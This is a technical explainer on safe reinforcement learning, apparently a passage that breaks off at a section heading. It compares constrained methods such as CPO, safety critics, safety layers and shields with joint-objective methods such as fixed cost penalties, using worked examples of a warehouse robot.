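# Safe reinforcement learning with safety as a joint objective instead of a restriction on the policy

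## What safe reinforcement learning asks for, and two ways to pursue it

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually favours the actions that earned more reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to do its task without causing harm, and in many applications to avoid harm even while it is still learning. Researchers pursue this in two broad ways. Constrained methods restrict the agent to behaviours that someone has judged safe. Joint-objective methods train the agent to improve its safety along with its task performance, without restricting which behaviours it can try.

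The difficulty comes from exploration. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a factory robot arm that moves at random early in training and could hit people working nearby. A barrier would protect them, but it wouldn't work for a robot that has to work among people. Simulators hide the problem because a simulated collision hurts no one, and they help only when the simulation is close enough to reality.

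### Return, cost and the cost limit

A robot carries parcels across a warehouse floor where people also walk. It must reach its goal quickly without hitting anyone. At each time step $t$ the robot is in a state $s_t$ (its position and speed, and the people its sensors detect) and takes an action $a_t$, such as a motor command. Its policy $\pi$, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot receives a reward $r_t$ for progress towards the goal. A separate signal, the cost $c_t$, equals 1 when the robot touches a person and 0 otherwise. Ray, Achiam and Amodei built the Safety Gym tasks in a similar way in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In these tasks, a robot navigates clutter, and each unsafe contact adds to a cost separate from the reward.

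Two numbers then describe a policy, its expected return and its expected cost over an episode (here, one trip):

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over many trips under policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number just below 1, makes later events count for less. This makes the mathematics easier but gives too little weight to later harm. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 300 counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. Ray and colleagues score their agents on undiscounted sums, and the examples below do the same.

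The standard formal problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state it as

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

The goal is to find the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost is at most $d$. A person chooses the cost limit $d$, and a policy that meets it is called feasible. With $d = 0.1$, the warehouse robot may touch people once in ten trips on average. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

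### What the limit applies to

A limit on expected cost still permits rare catastrophes. Suppose one policy touches one person on 10% of its trips, while another touches no one on 99% of its trips but hits a group of people on the other 1%, making ten contacts each time. Both average 0.1 contacts per trip, so both are feasible at $d = 0.1$. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the CMDP in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*.

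The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes expected, probabilistic and state-wise limits. A probabilistic limit caps the chance that a trip contains any violation at all. The two policies above now come apart, with chances of 10% and 1%, but a cap of 5% admits the one that ploughs into groups, because this kind of limit ignores how bad a bad trip is. Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two limits relate. The probability of at least one unsafe step can never exceed the expected number of unsafe steps:

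$$\Pr(\text{any unsafe step}) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A policy that keeps the expected count below 0.05 therefore also keeps the probability below 0.05. The reverse is not true, and the guarantee no longer holds if the expected count discounts later steps.

A limit on every step is stricter. Its strongest form requires, with probability 1, that the cost at each step stay under a threshold, which means the warehouse robot must never make contact. Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations, and one result connects total budgets to step-by-step limits. The robot starts with a budget $\eta_0 = \xi$, and after each step the remaining budget becomes $\eta_{t+1} = (\eta_t - c_t)/\gamma$. Since costs are never negative, the total stays within $\xi$ exactly when no step costs more than the budget remaining before it. A designer can therefore enforce a limit on the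 whole trip by checking each step against the remaining budget.

According to Wachi and colleagues, the stricter formulations usually give more safety and less reward. Oh and colleagues use a strict formulation that requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero, which they describe as a CMDP with a budget of zero. With an infinite budget, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

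### When the limit applies

Training runs a sequence of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N$, and the robot acts under each of them. A limit on the finished policy restricts only $J_c(\pi_N)$. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) require $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$ in every training episode $n$, reasoning that a robot may be slow while it learns but must not be dangerous. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives collisions by self-driving cars and physical damage to robots as examples of what violations during training can cause.

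Few established methods guarantee safety during training. Wachi and colleagues list 18 algorithms that learn by interaction under an expected-cost limit. Six are proven safe after convergence, and only one of those is also proven safe during training. The other twelve, including several of the most widely used, have neither proof. They may still be safe in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

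Experiments therefore need to count harm during training. Ray and colleagues report the final policy's return and cost, along with a cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the total number of steps. If trips last 1,000 steps and $d = 0.1$, the average training trip meets the limit when the cost rate is at most 0.0001. They concede that a long run can hide a bad start in the average, and that a policy that alternates between safe and reckless behavior can score the same as a steady one.

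Oh and colleagues' experiments show why testing only the finished policy is not enough to assess safety. They trained a simulated car with soft actor-critic, an ordinary algorithm whose only safety signal was that a violation ended the episode. The total number of violations rose, then levelled off as the car learned to avoid walls and pillars. A test after training would have shown that the car drove fairly carefully, but it would not have counted the crashes the car learned from.

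### Comparing policies on two scores

With a single score, any two policies have an order. With two they may not. Here are four policies for the warehouse robot, with invented figures:

| Policy | Return | Expected contacts per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 90 | 2.0 |
| Weave | 80 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 60 | 0.05 |
| Dither | 55 | 0.5 |

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and strictly better on at least one. Formally, $\pi$ dominates $\pi'$ when $J_r(\pi) \ge J_r(\pi')$ and $J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi')$, with at least one inequality strict. Weave dominates Dither because it is faster and no more dangerous. Neither Sprint nor Wait dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates make up the Pareto front, here Sprint, Weave and Wait. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning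 and Planning* that dominance is only a partial ordering, so choosing within the front takes further information about what people want.

A cost limit supplies that information. At $d = 0.5$ the best feasible policy is Weave, at $d = 0.1$ it is Wait, and at $d = 0.01$ none of the four is feasible. The slope of the front shows how much return is lost by tightening the limit. Moving from Sprint to Weave loses about 7 points of return for each contact avoided, and moving from Weave to Wait loses about 44. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) traced fronts of this kind on eight simulated tasks, training with 25 different weights on cost for each. The slopes differed between tasks and also along a single front, so how good a method looks may depend on the cost limit.

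Ray and colleagues argue that safety saturates, meaning that past some point, fewer contacts no longer make the system usefully safer. In the CMDP, the cost limit marks that point, while the multi-objective formulation behind the Pareto view has no standard equivalent. Ray and colleagues therefore rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. At $d = 0.5$, this puts Sprint below Dither, even though nobody working from the Pareto front would choose Dither.

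### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

Much of the argument over constraints is hard to follow because the word "unconstrained" has three meanings. It can mean that the problem sets no limit on cost. It can mean that there is a limit, but policies tried during the search may break it. Or it can mean that nothing filters the actions, so the robot executes every action the policy outputs. A method may be unconstrained in one of these senses and constrained in another.

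The simplest joint-objective method subtracts a fixed weight times the cost from the reward and maximises the result. It has no cost limit, no restriction on the search and no filter. OpenAI compares this method to paying a self-driving car for each trip and fining it for each collision. If the pay is high enough, reckless driving is worth the fines. Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning (SORL) scales the task reward according to predicted danger, and it also has no cost limit, search restriction or filter.

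Lagrangian methods are the family most often misclassified. They start from a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a stated limit and adjust a penalty during training, raising it while the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it while the agent stays within it. The final policy is meant to satisfy the limit, but policies tried during training may exceed it. Spoor and colleagues explain that the original CMDP requires every update to produce a feasible policy, whereas the Lagrangian form turns the limit into a penalty and so softens it during training. Most authors classify these methods as constrained reinforcement learning, which is right about the goal, but in what they allow the robot to do during its first thousand trips, they belong with the joint-objective methods.

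Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, restricts each update to nearby policies that it estimates will satisfy the safety constraints. The estimate can be wrong, so the new policy may still violate the constraints, but the accompanying theorem bounds by how much. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes CPO with the soft-constraint methods because they leave the agent free to explore any action and offer no formal guarantee of safety.

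Safety filters check each action a policy proposes and replace any that would be unsafe. Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, SOOPER, combines such a filter with unconstrained training. It starts with a cautious policy that is already safe. While a second policy controls the real robot, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the cautious policy took over. When the sum reaches the limit $d$, SOOPER hands control to the cautious policy. The second policy trains in a learned simulation with no constraint, where an episode ends whenever the handover would have occurred. Under the paper's assumptions, every real episode meets the limit with high probability.

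| Family | Problem states a limit | Policies run in training must meet it | Filter on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight on cost | No | No | No |
| SORL | No | No | No |
| Lagrangian methods | Yes | No | No |
| CPO | Yes | Approximately | No |
| Safety filter | Yes, often zero violations | Yes, if the filter is valid | Yes |
| SOOPER | Yes | Yes, with high probability | Yes |

### The dispute

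Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, argue against restriction because methods built on the CMDP tend to settle on inferior policies when the safety threshold is badly tuned. They argue that an open search can find a natural balance between safety and performance without that tuning. Krasowski and colleagues argue for restriction because an agent free to explore every action can be unsafe during training, especially early on, and usually becomes safer without any formal guarantee of safety. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out in advance which weight on cost will produce a desired collision rate, and that even the right weight does not keep training safe. The Lagrangian methods they tested as constrained baselines do not keep training safe either. Restriction also need not reduce performance. Oh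 and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which intervenes only when an action would leave the largest set of states in which safety can be maintained, does not reduce final return. But designers must first obtain such a filter, and provable safety generally requires a model of the robot and its surroundings that covers everything relevant to safety. Krasowski and colleagues grant that soft methods need no such model and suit settings where an unsafe action does little damage. The choice therefore depends largely on how much harm a violation does during learning and how much the designers know about the system before learning starts.

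## Methods that keep the policy inside a safe set, and how they lose performance

CPO restricts how training changes the policy, while safety critics, safety layers and shields restrict individual actions. Both kinds of restriction can reduce task performance, but for different reasons.

### How CPO changes a policy

A policy network has thousands of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training improves the policy by changing them. CPO changes them in small steps. At each update it runs the current policy $\pi_k$ for a batch of trips and estimates four quantities:

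- $g$, the reward gradient, which is the direction of parameter change that raises expected return fastest;
- $b$, the cost gradient, which is the direction that raises expected cost fastest;
- $c = J_c(\pi_k) - d$, the amount by which the current policy exceeds the cost limit (negative if it is under the limit);
- $H$, a matrix that converts a change in parameters into a change in behaviour.

CPO then looks for the parameter change $x$ that solves

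$$\max_x \; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^\top x \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta.$$

The condition on $c$ is the cost limit, with cost approximated as a linear function of the parameters. The condition on $H$ defines the trust region, which keeps the average difference between the old and new policies' action probabilities below a small number $\delta$. Achiam and colleagues need a trust region because the batch records only what happens under the current policy. A very different policy would take the warehouse robot to places where the batch contains no data, and the estimates of $g$ and $b$ would be useless there.

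Since the straight-line approximation can be wrong even close to the current policy, CPO checks the proposed step against the batch and shortens it until the estimated cost is acceptable.

Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back. CPO then takes a recovery step:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b.$$

The reward gradient does not appear in this formula. The whole permitted change goes into lowering cost, whatever that does to the robot's deliveries.

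### One update in numbers

Suppose a policy has two parameters, and each change to them can have a Euclidean length of at most 1. The reward gradient is $g = (1, 0)$, the cost gradient is $b = (0.8, 0.6)$, and the policy is exactly at its cost limit.

Without a cost limit, the best step is $(1, 0)$. It raises return by 1 but also raises cost by 0.8, so CPO rules it out. A permitted step $(x_1, x_2)$ must satisfy $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 \le 0$. Of the permitted steps with length at most 1, $(0.6, -0.8)$ raises return the most. It leaves cost unchanged, because $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$, and raises return by 0.6, which is 60% of the gain possible without the cost limit.

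At the cost limit, the share the robot keeps is the sine of the angle between the reward and cost gradients. Here the angle is about 37 degrees, so the robot keeps about 60%. At 10 degrees it would keep only 17%. At 90 degrees or more, the best step for reward would not raise cost, so the robot would lose nothing.

The starting cost matters too. With the same gradients, CPO takes these steps:

| Cost before the update | Step | Change in return | Change in cost |
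|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more below the limit | (1, 0) | +1.00 | +0.80 |
| 0.4 below | (0.87, −0.49) | +0.87 | +0.40 |
| At the limit | (0.6, −0.8) | +0.60 | 0 |
| 0.6 above | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.60 |
| 1 or more above | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.80 | −1.00 |

A policy that is between 0.6 and 1 above the limit still has a feasible step, but its return falls. If the policy is more than 1 above the limit, only the recovery step remains.

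CPO resembles a joint-objective method because it in effect computes a new weight on cost at every update, choosing the weight that just satisfies the linearised limit. The step $(0.6, -0.8)$, for example, points in the same direction as $g - 0.8b$, the gradient of return minus 0.8 times cost.

Projection-based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), a close relative of CPO, loses more of the reward gain. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, gives its formula. PCPO first takes the full reward step and then moves the result back to the nearest point that meets the limit. In this example, it goes to $(1, 0)$ and then back to $(0.36, -0.48)$. The final step points in the same direction as CPO's but is shorter, and it keeps only 36% of the gain.

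### How CPO gets stuck

Losing 40% of the gain at one update only slows learning. It is more serious when the policy stops improving altogether. *SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2026) explains how this can happen when the cost limit is zero. Recovery steps reduce cost without taking reward into account, so they tend to end at a very conservative policy. Any improvement in the task from there requires a temporary rise in cost, which CPO's next update does not allow.

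The warehouse robot shows why, because the easiest way for it to stop touching people is to stop moving. Its cost is then zero, but so is its progress. Weaving between people might be both quick and safe, but the parameters for weaving are many small steps away, and a robot that is only beginning to move again will bump into someone. From a standstill, moving more raises both the reward and the cost, so the two gradients point in almost the same direction. The sine of the angle between them is close to zero, and so is the permitted gain.

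With a positive limit such as $d = 0.1$, the motionless robot can change its policy as long as it makes at most 0.1 contacts per trip. It still gets stuck if learning to weave requires passing through a stage with 0.3 contacts per trip.

In Kanwar and colleagues' tests with a cost limit of zero, CPO ended with negative reward on six of eight tasks, and its updates were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed against it. This fits their account, but on most of those tasks CPO's average cost was still well above zero when training ended. CPO may have spent training in a recovery phase that it never completed, rather than becoming trapped after completing one.

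The evidence at a more generous cost limit is mixed. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that CPO's update has a solution only where the trust region overlaps the feasible region. Their method, FCPO, replaces the limit inside each update with a penalty on the excess, so an update always has a solution. With a cost limit of 25, CPO earned a return of 39 on a swimming task and FCPO earned 147. They attribute CPO's low score to its conservatism, but a Lagrangian method without CPO's restriction on each update scored only 41 on the same task, so the restriction is unlikely to explain the whole gap. CPO was also not reliably safe in these tests. Its average cost exceeded 25 on four of the eight tasks, although one of those four results is identical to another method's and may be a copying error.

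CPO may lose some performance because of its approximations. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) introduces FOCOPS, which solves nearly the same problem at each update but avoids CPO's second-order calculations. It first finds the best of all possible policies that satisfy the constraints, then fits the network to it. On a running task in Sun and colleagues' comparison, FOCOPS reached a reward of 2,875 at almost no cost, while CPO reached 1,844 at a cost of 21. FOCOPS also restricts the policy, so the restriction alone does not explain CPO's lower reward on that task. However, on two tasks that involved moving in a circle, FOCOPS had average costs of 84 and 92.

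### Learning which actions are dangerous

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) rejects CPO for systems such as data-centre cooling, because CPO limits only average cost and temperatures in these systems must stay below a threshold at all times. Methods that check each action suit such systems better, but they need a way to tell which actions are dangerous.

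One way is to learn it from experience. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to an unsafe state later. Let $I(s)$ equal 1 if state $s$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and let the episode end at the first unsafe state. The critic's value for action $a$ in state $s$ should then satisfy

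$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + \big(1 - I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the policy's next action. In words, the danger of an action is the danger of what comes next, reduced slightly by the discount $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. Training takes recorded steps and adjusts the network until the two sides agree. Suppose the robot hits someone at step 10. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, the critic learns a value of 0.9 for the action at step 9, then 0.81 for the one at step 8, and so on backwards, if the collision was certain from those points.

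The critic's estimate of an action's danger depends on how the robot behaves afterwards. Early in training the policy is nearly random, so a careful action may be followed by a reckless one. A critic trained on all the data would rate careful actions as dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues avoid this by training the critic on recent trips in which it was already filtering the robot's actions.

A method that uses the critic also needs a threshold $\epsilon$, above which an action counts as too dangerous. The discount determines how early a collision exceeds this threshold. With a threshold of 0.1 and $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.7$, a certain collision exceeds it only within six steps, because $0.7^6 \approx 0.12$ and $0.7^7 \approx 0.08$. With $\gamma_{\text{safe}} = 0.9$, it does so up to 21 steps away. But the critic then gives about the same value to a certain collision 21 steps away as to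 a 12% chance of one at the next step, and these may call for different responses.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) plotted its critics' values on navigation tasks at different discounts. A higher discount gave earlier warning near obstacles, but when it was too high, high values spread over most of the map and the critic no longer separated safe states from unsafe ones.

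### Rejecting actions above a threshold

Srinivasan and colleagues use their critic in an algorithm called Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL). At each step, SQRL draws several candidate actions from the policy, discards those whose critic value exceeds $\epsilon$, and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest critic value. SQRL also adds a Lagrangian penalty on danger when it trains the policy, so it combines a restriction on actions with a joint objective.

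SQRL first trains its critic on an easier or safer task where failures are tolerable, such as a simulation. It then uses that critic while learning the real task.

One of their experiments shows how the threshold $\epsilon$ affects a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on the far side of two lava pits. A narrow bridge between the pits leads straight to the goal, a longer path goes around them, and random noise disturbs every movement. The agent took the longer path with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the bridge with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Which route is better depends on how bad it is to fall in.

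If the threshold is too loose, the agent accepts actions from which it cannot recover, and if it is too tight for the task, the agent rejects actions that it needs. In SQRL, the fallback actions typically steadied the robot but left it unable to earn much more reward in that episode. On a task where a robot hand turns a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but an unconstrained learner turned it better.

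Tuning is difficult because practitioners discover a bad setting through either failures or wasted training. Srinivasan and colleagues tune both the threshold and the discount during the first stage because tuning on the real task would be unsafe. The tuned values suit the real task only to the extent that it resembles the first-stage task. This supports part of Honari and colleagues' complaint that constrained methods end up with inferior policies when the safety threshold is badly tuned.

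Errors in the critic have similar effects, but overestimates of danger are harder to correct than underestimates. If the critic underestimates a danger, the robot eventually has the accident, and the new data raises the estimate. But the robot never takes an action whose danger is overestimated, so it collects no data showing that the action is harmless. SQRL reduces this problem during its first stage by choosing actions just below the threshold, where new data improves the critic most.

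*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) tests SQRL's critic on a double integrator, a simple system, described by a position and a velocity, whose truly safe states are known. The critic mostly identified these states, but its success depended heavily on the choice of threshold, so even a reasonably good critic can make a poor filter if the threshold is badly chosen.

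### Handing over to a recovery policy

Rejecting unsafe actions only helps if the policy also proposes safe ones, and a policy trained only to reach the goal may not propose any when it is in danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train a task policy only to maximise reward and a separate recovery policy only to minimise the safety critic's value. When the task policy proposes an action whose value under the safety critic is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

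This makes learning harder. Suppose the task policy proposes driving forward, the recovery policy brakes, and the robot stops. If the training data records "braked, then stopped", the task policy learns nothing about its own proposal and keeps making it. Recovery RL instead records "proposed driving forward, then stopped", so the task policy learns that dangerous proposals don't advance the task. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task.

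A threshold that is too tight keeps the recovery policy in control most of the time, so the task policy explores little, while one that is too loose delays the handover until the recovery policy can no longer prevent a violation. Violations can also occur after an accurate warning. In most of Thananjeyan and colleagues' tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy could not avert it. They suggest that the system could call a human supervisor at this point, which would help only if the warning came early enough for a person to act.

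The quality of the recovery policy also determines how much critic error the system can tolerate. On tasks where a robot arm had to lift a block without knocking over others, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model of the arm's movements did much better than one that only followed the critic. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect planning compensates for the critic's mistakes.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety, including SQRL, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations over the whole of training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in six simulated tasks. In most of these tasks it succeeded about as often as the alternatives, or more often, and had fewer violations. In a test on a real surgical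 robot, it scored about three times higher. These are strong results for separating the two goals, though the comparison favours Recovery RL somewhat. They tuned the discount and threshold for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods with a safety critic. The fixed-penalty method also received no examples of violations before training, while Recovery RL had up to 20,000 recorded steps on one task. On that task it still did well with 1,000 steps, but much worse with fewer.

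On the same block-lifting task, Recovery RL had few violations over a range of thresholds, whereas the penalty methods' results depended heavily on the weight. So a threshold can be easier to set than a weight, at least once someone has found a suitable discount.

### Correcting an action with a safety layer

Some dangers are simple physical quantities, such as a temperature or the distance to a wall. Dalal and colleagues use this in a safety layer, a short calculation that changes a proposed action as little as possible to keep such a quantity within its limit. Their model predicts one step ahead. If $\bar{c}(s)$ is the current reading and $C$ the highest permitted one, the model assumes

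$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + w(s)^\top a,$$

where a neural network supplies $w(s)$, the effect of each part of the action on the reading. If the policy proposes action $\mu$, the nearest action that satisfies the model is

$$a^* = \mu - \lambda\, w(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{w(s)^\top \mu + \bar{c}(s) - C}{w(s)^\top w(s)}\right\}.$$

Suppose the warehouse robot's reading of its closeness to a wall is 0.5, and the limit is 0.8. The robot proposes to drive forward at full speed, $\mu = 1$, and the network estimates $w = 0.5$. The predicted reading is $0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0$, which is over the limit. The formula gives $\lambda = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8$ and a corrected speed of $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, which brings the predicted reading down to exactly 0.8.

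A tighter limit of 0.6 would restrict the robot to a speed of 0.2, while a limit at the wall itself would leave no margin for error. A wrong model has the same effect as a loose limit. If the true value of $w$ were 0.7, the corrected action would take the robot to 0.92 instead of the 0.8 that the safety layer predicted.

The method's two most important assumptions are that only one limit is active at a time and that predicting one step ahead is enough. In a corner, the correction for one wall could push the robot into the other. Dalal and colleagues had no trouble with corners in their simulations, and they suggest treating two walls as a single limit on the smaller distance. A heavy robot may also need several steps to stop, so they make it stop short of the true boundary, which works when actions have fairly short-term effects. The margin has to grow with the robot's speed and weight, and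 a larger margin puts more of the floor off limits.

Zhao and colleagues describe an alternative, the unrolling safety layer, which repeatedly adjusts the action to lower a learned estimate of future cost. It can account for costs more than one step ahead, but it depends on that estimate being right.

### Shields built from a model

A shield plans further ahead, using a model that designers supply before learning starts. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) start with a safety rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. For example, a water tank must always hold at least one litre, or a valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. The model is a simplified version of the environment, and it must include everything the real environment could do.

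An algorithm then treats safety as a game between the agent and its environment, and finds every state from which the agent can stay safe forever, however the environment responds. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent within those states. It either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

Alshiekh and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything looks wrong. In a small version, the car moves along a row of squares towards the edge. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, then moves as many squares as its new speed. At speed 3, it needs three squares to stop, moving two and then one. With only two squares left it is certain to fall, even though it is still on solid ground. If the car is five squares from the edge at speed 2, the shield forbids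 it to accelerate, because it would then have two squares left at speed 3. The shield allows it to keep its speed, because it would then have three squares left and need only one to stop.

A shield like this has no numerical threshold, but the caution built into its model has the same effect. If the designers assume that the brakes might fail at any step, the shield will keep the car far from the edge and may make the task impossible. If they assume perfect brakes but the road is icy, the shield will allow actions that send the car over the edge. The shield interferes as little as possible only relative to its model, and a coarse model can make it forbid many harmless actions. Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce final return, but their proof does not cover this kind of shield.

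### What a restriction can prevent

Dalal and colleagues point out that an agent protected only by a penalty must violate the limits often enough for the bad outcomes to lower its estimates of the value of the actions that led to them. Even then, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. A correct shield blocks a dangerous action the first time the agent proposes it, however much reward the action would bring. This is the strongest reason to accept a restriction, but it applies in full only when the model is correct before training begins.

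CPO offers weaker protection. Achiam and colleagues derive an update that would keep every policy feasible if the initial one is, but its steps may be too small to be practical. The version they use satisfies a looser bound:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the most that choosing one action with the new policy, then following the old one, could change future cost from any state. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the permitted excess is 1,400 times $\epsilon_c$. Even if $\epsilon_c$ were 0.001, the bound would allow 1.4 contacts above the warehouse limit of 0.1. The bound also assumes that CPO solves its update exactly, but in practice CPO uses approximations and a limited batch of trips.

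In the original experiments, CPO did much better than the bound. Its cost stayed close to the limit through most of training, while a Lagrangian method often overshot. On one task, a four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly met the limit until about the 350th update, when it learned to run and its cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. On most tasks, CPO was helped by a safety margin, which Achiam and colleagues created by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This margin compensated for almost all of the approximation error.

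Achiam (2021) writes in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that later tests on the Safety Gym benchmark exposed CPO's limits and prompted a turn to improved Lagrangian methods.

Learned filters also depend on strong assumptions. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below its threshold on the new task if the critic is exact, its training data covers every situation the robot will meet, and every safe state has a safe action. They say they do not make these assumptions in their experiments. Even so, a simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in about 5% of episodes, a third as often as an unconstrained learner.

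A learned filter also needs examples of danger, so some violations have to happen. SQRL collects them in its first training stage. Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, stopping each at the first violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered their robots into obstacles. If designers can arrange violations with little harm, in a simulator or under supervision, the robot can start its real task with a filter already trained on what to avoid. Otherwise, the filter starts with almost as little information about danger as a penalised learner.

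## Adding reward and safety with a fixed weight: when it finds the right policy and when it cannot

A fixed-weight method trains the policy to maximise return minus a constant multiple of cost:

$$J_w(\pi) = J_r(\pi) - w\,J_c(\pi).$$

The fixed weight $w$ sets how many units of return one unit of cost cancels. Return and cost are both sums over steps, so an ordinary learner can maximise $J_w$ by using $r_t - w c_t as its reward. A designer with a cost limit $d$ in mind has to find a weight for which the learned policy meets that limit.

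*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives three reasons why adding a penalty with a fixed weight is popular. It leaves a single number to optimise, so existing training code works unchanged. It needs only the gradient of that number, and a training step takes about as long as it would without the penalty. *SafeDojo* (2026), which presents a method for training robot policies, treats the weighted sum as straightforward but rejects it because the balance between reward and cost then depends on a hand-picked weight.

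The best policy changes at weights equal to the slopes of the warehouse robot's Pareto front. Sprint has the highest score at weights below about 7, Weave between 7 and 44, and Wait above 44. Raising the weight from 10 to 40 therefore has no effect on which policy is best, but raising it from 43 to 46 changes the best policy from Weave to Wait.

### A limit that falls between two policies

Suppose the cost limit is 2 and a robot has three policies. It can also toss a coin before each trip to decide which policy to follow.

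| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at $w=1$ | Score at $w=1.5$ | Score at $w=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 7 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The best way to keep expected cost at or below 2 is to follow A on half of the trips and B on the other half, which gives a return of 7. B has the highest score when the weight is below 1.5, and A does when it is above 1.5. At exactly 1.5, A, B and every mixture of the two score 4, so maximising the score does not single out the even mixture.

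The mixture may not be what the designer wanted either, because its cost is 4 on half of its trips, twice the limit. Policy C has a cost of 1.5 on every trip and earns only one point less, but no weight selects it because either A or B scores higher at every weight. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (2026) gives the general rule that trying many weights recovers only points on the convex hull of the achievable front. On a plot of return against cost, the hull is the shape of a string pulled tight around all the points, and C lies inside it.

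The fixed weight works much better when the front is curved. If the robot can choose any cost $x$ between 0 and 3 by adjusting its speed, and its return is $6x - x^2$, then maximising $6x - x^2 - wx$ gives a cost of $x = (6-w)/2$. A weight of 2 gives a cost of exactly 2, with no ties, and lowering the weight to 1.9 raises the cost by only 0.05. With finitely many states and actions, the front always consists of straight edges, and the harm from jumping between corners depends on the length of the edge around the cost limit. In a large problem, that edge may be so short that the jump does little harm.

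Jumps do occur in practice. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports results for nine weights from 0 to 1 on a task where the agent should avoid lava. Even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to their minimum. The shape of the front may not be the only cause, because the learning algorithm rescales the combined rewards within each group of trips, which can make a tiny penalty count almost as much as a large one.

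### What a zero duality gap guarantees

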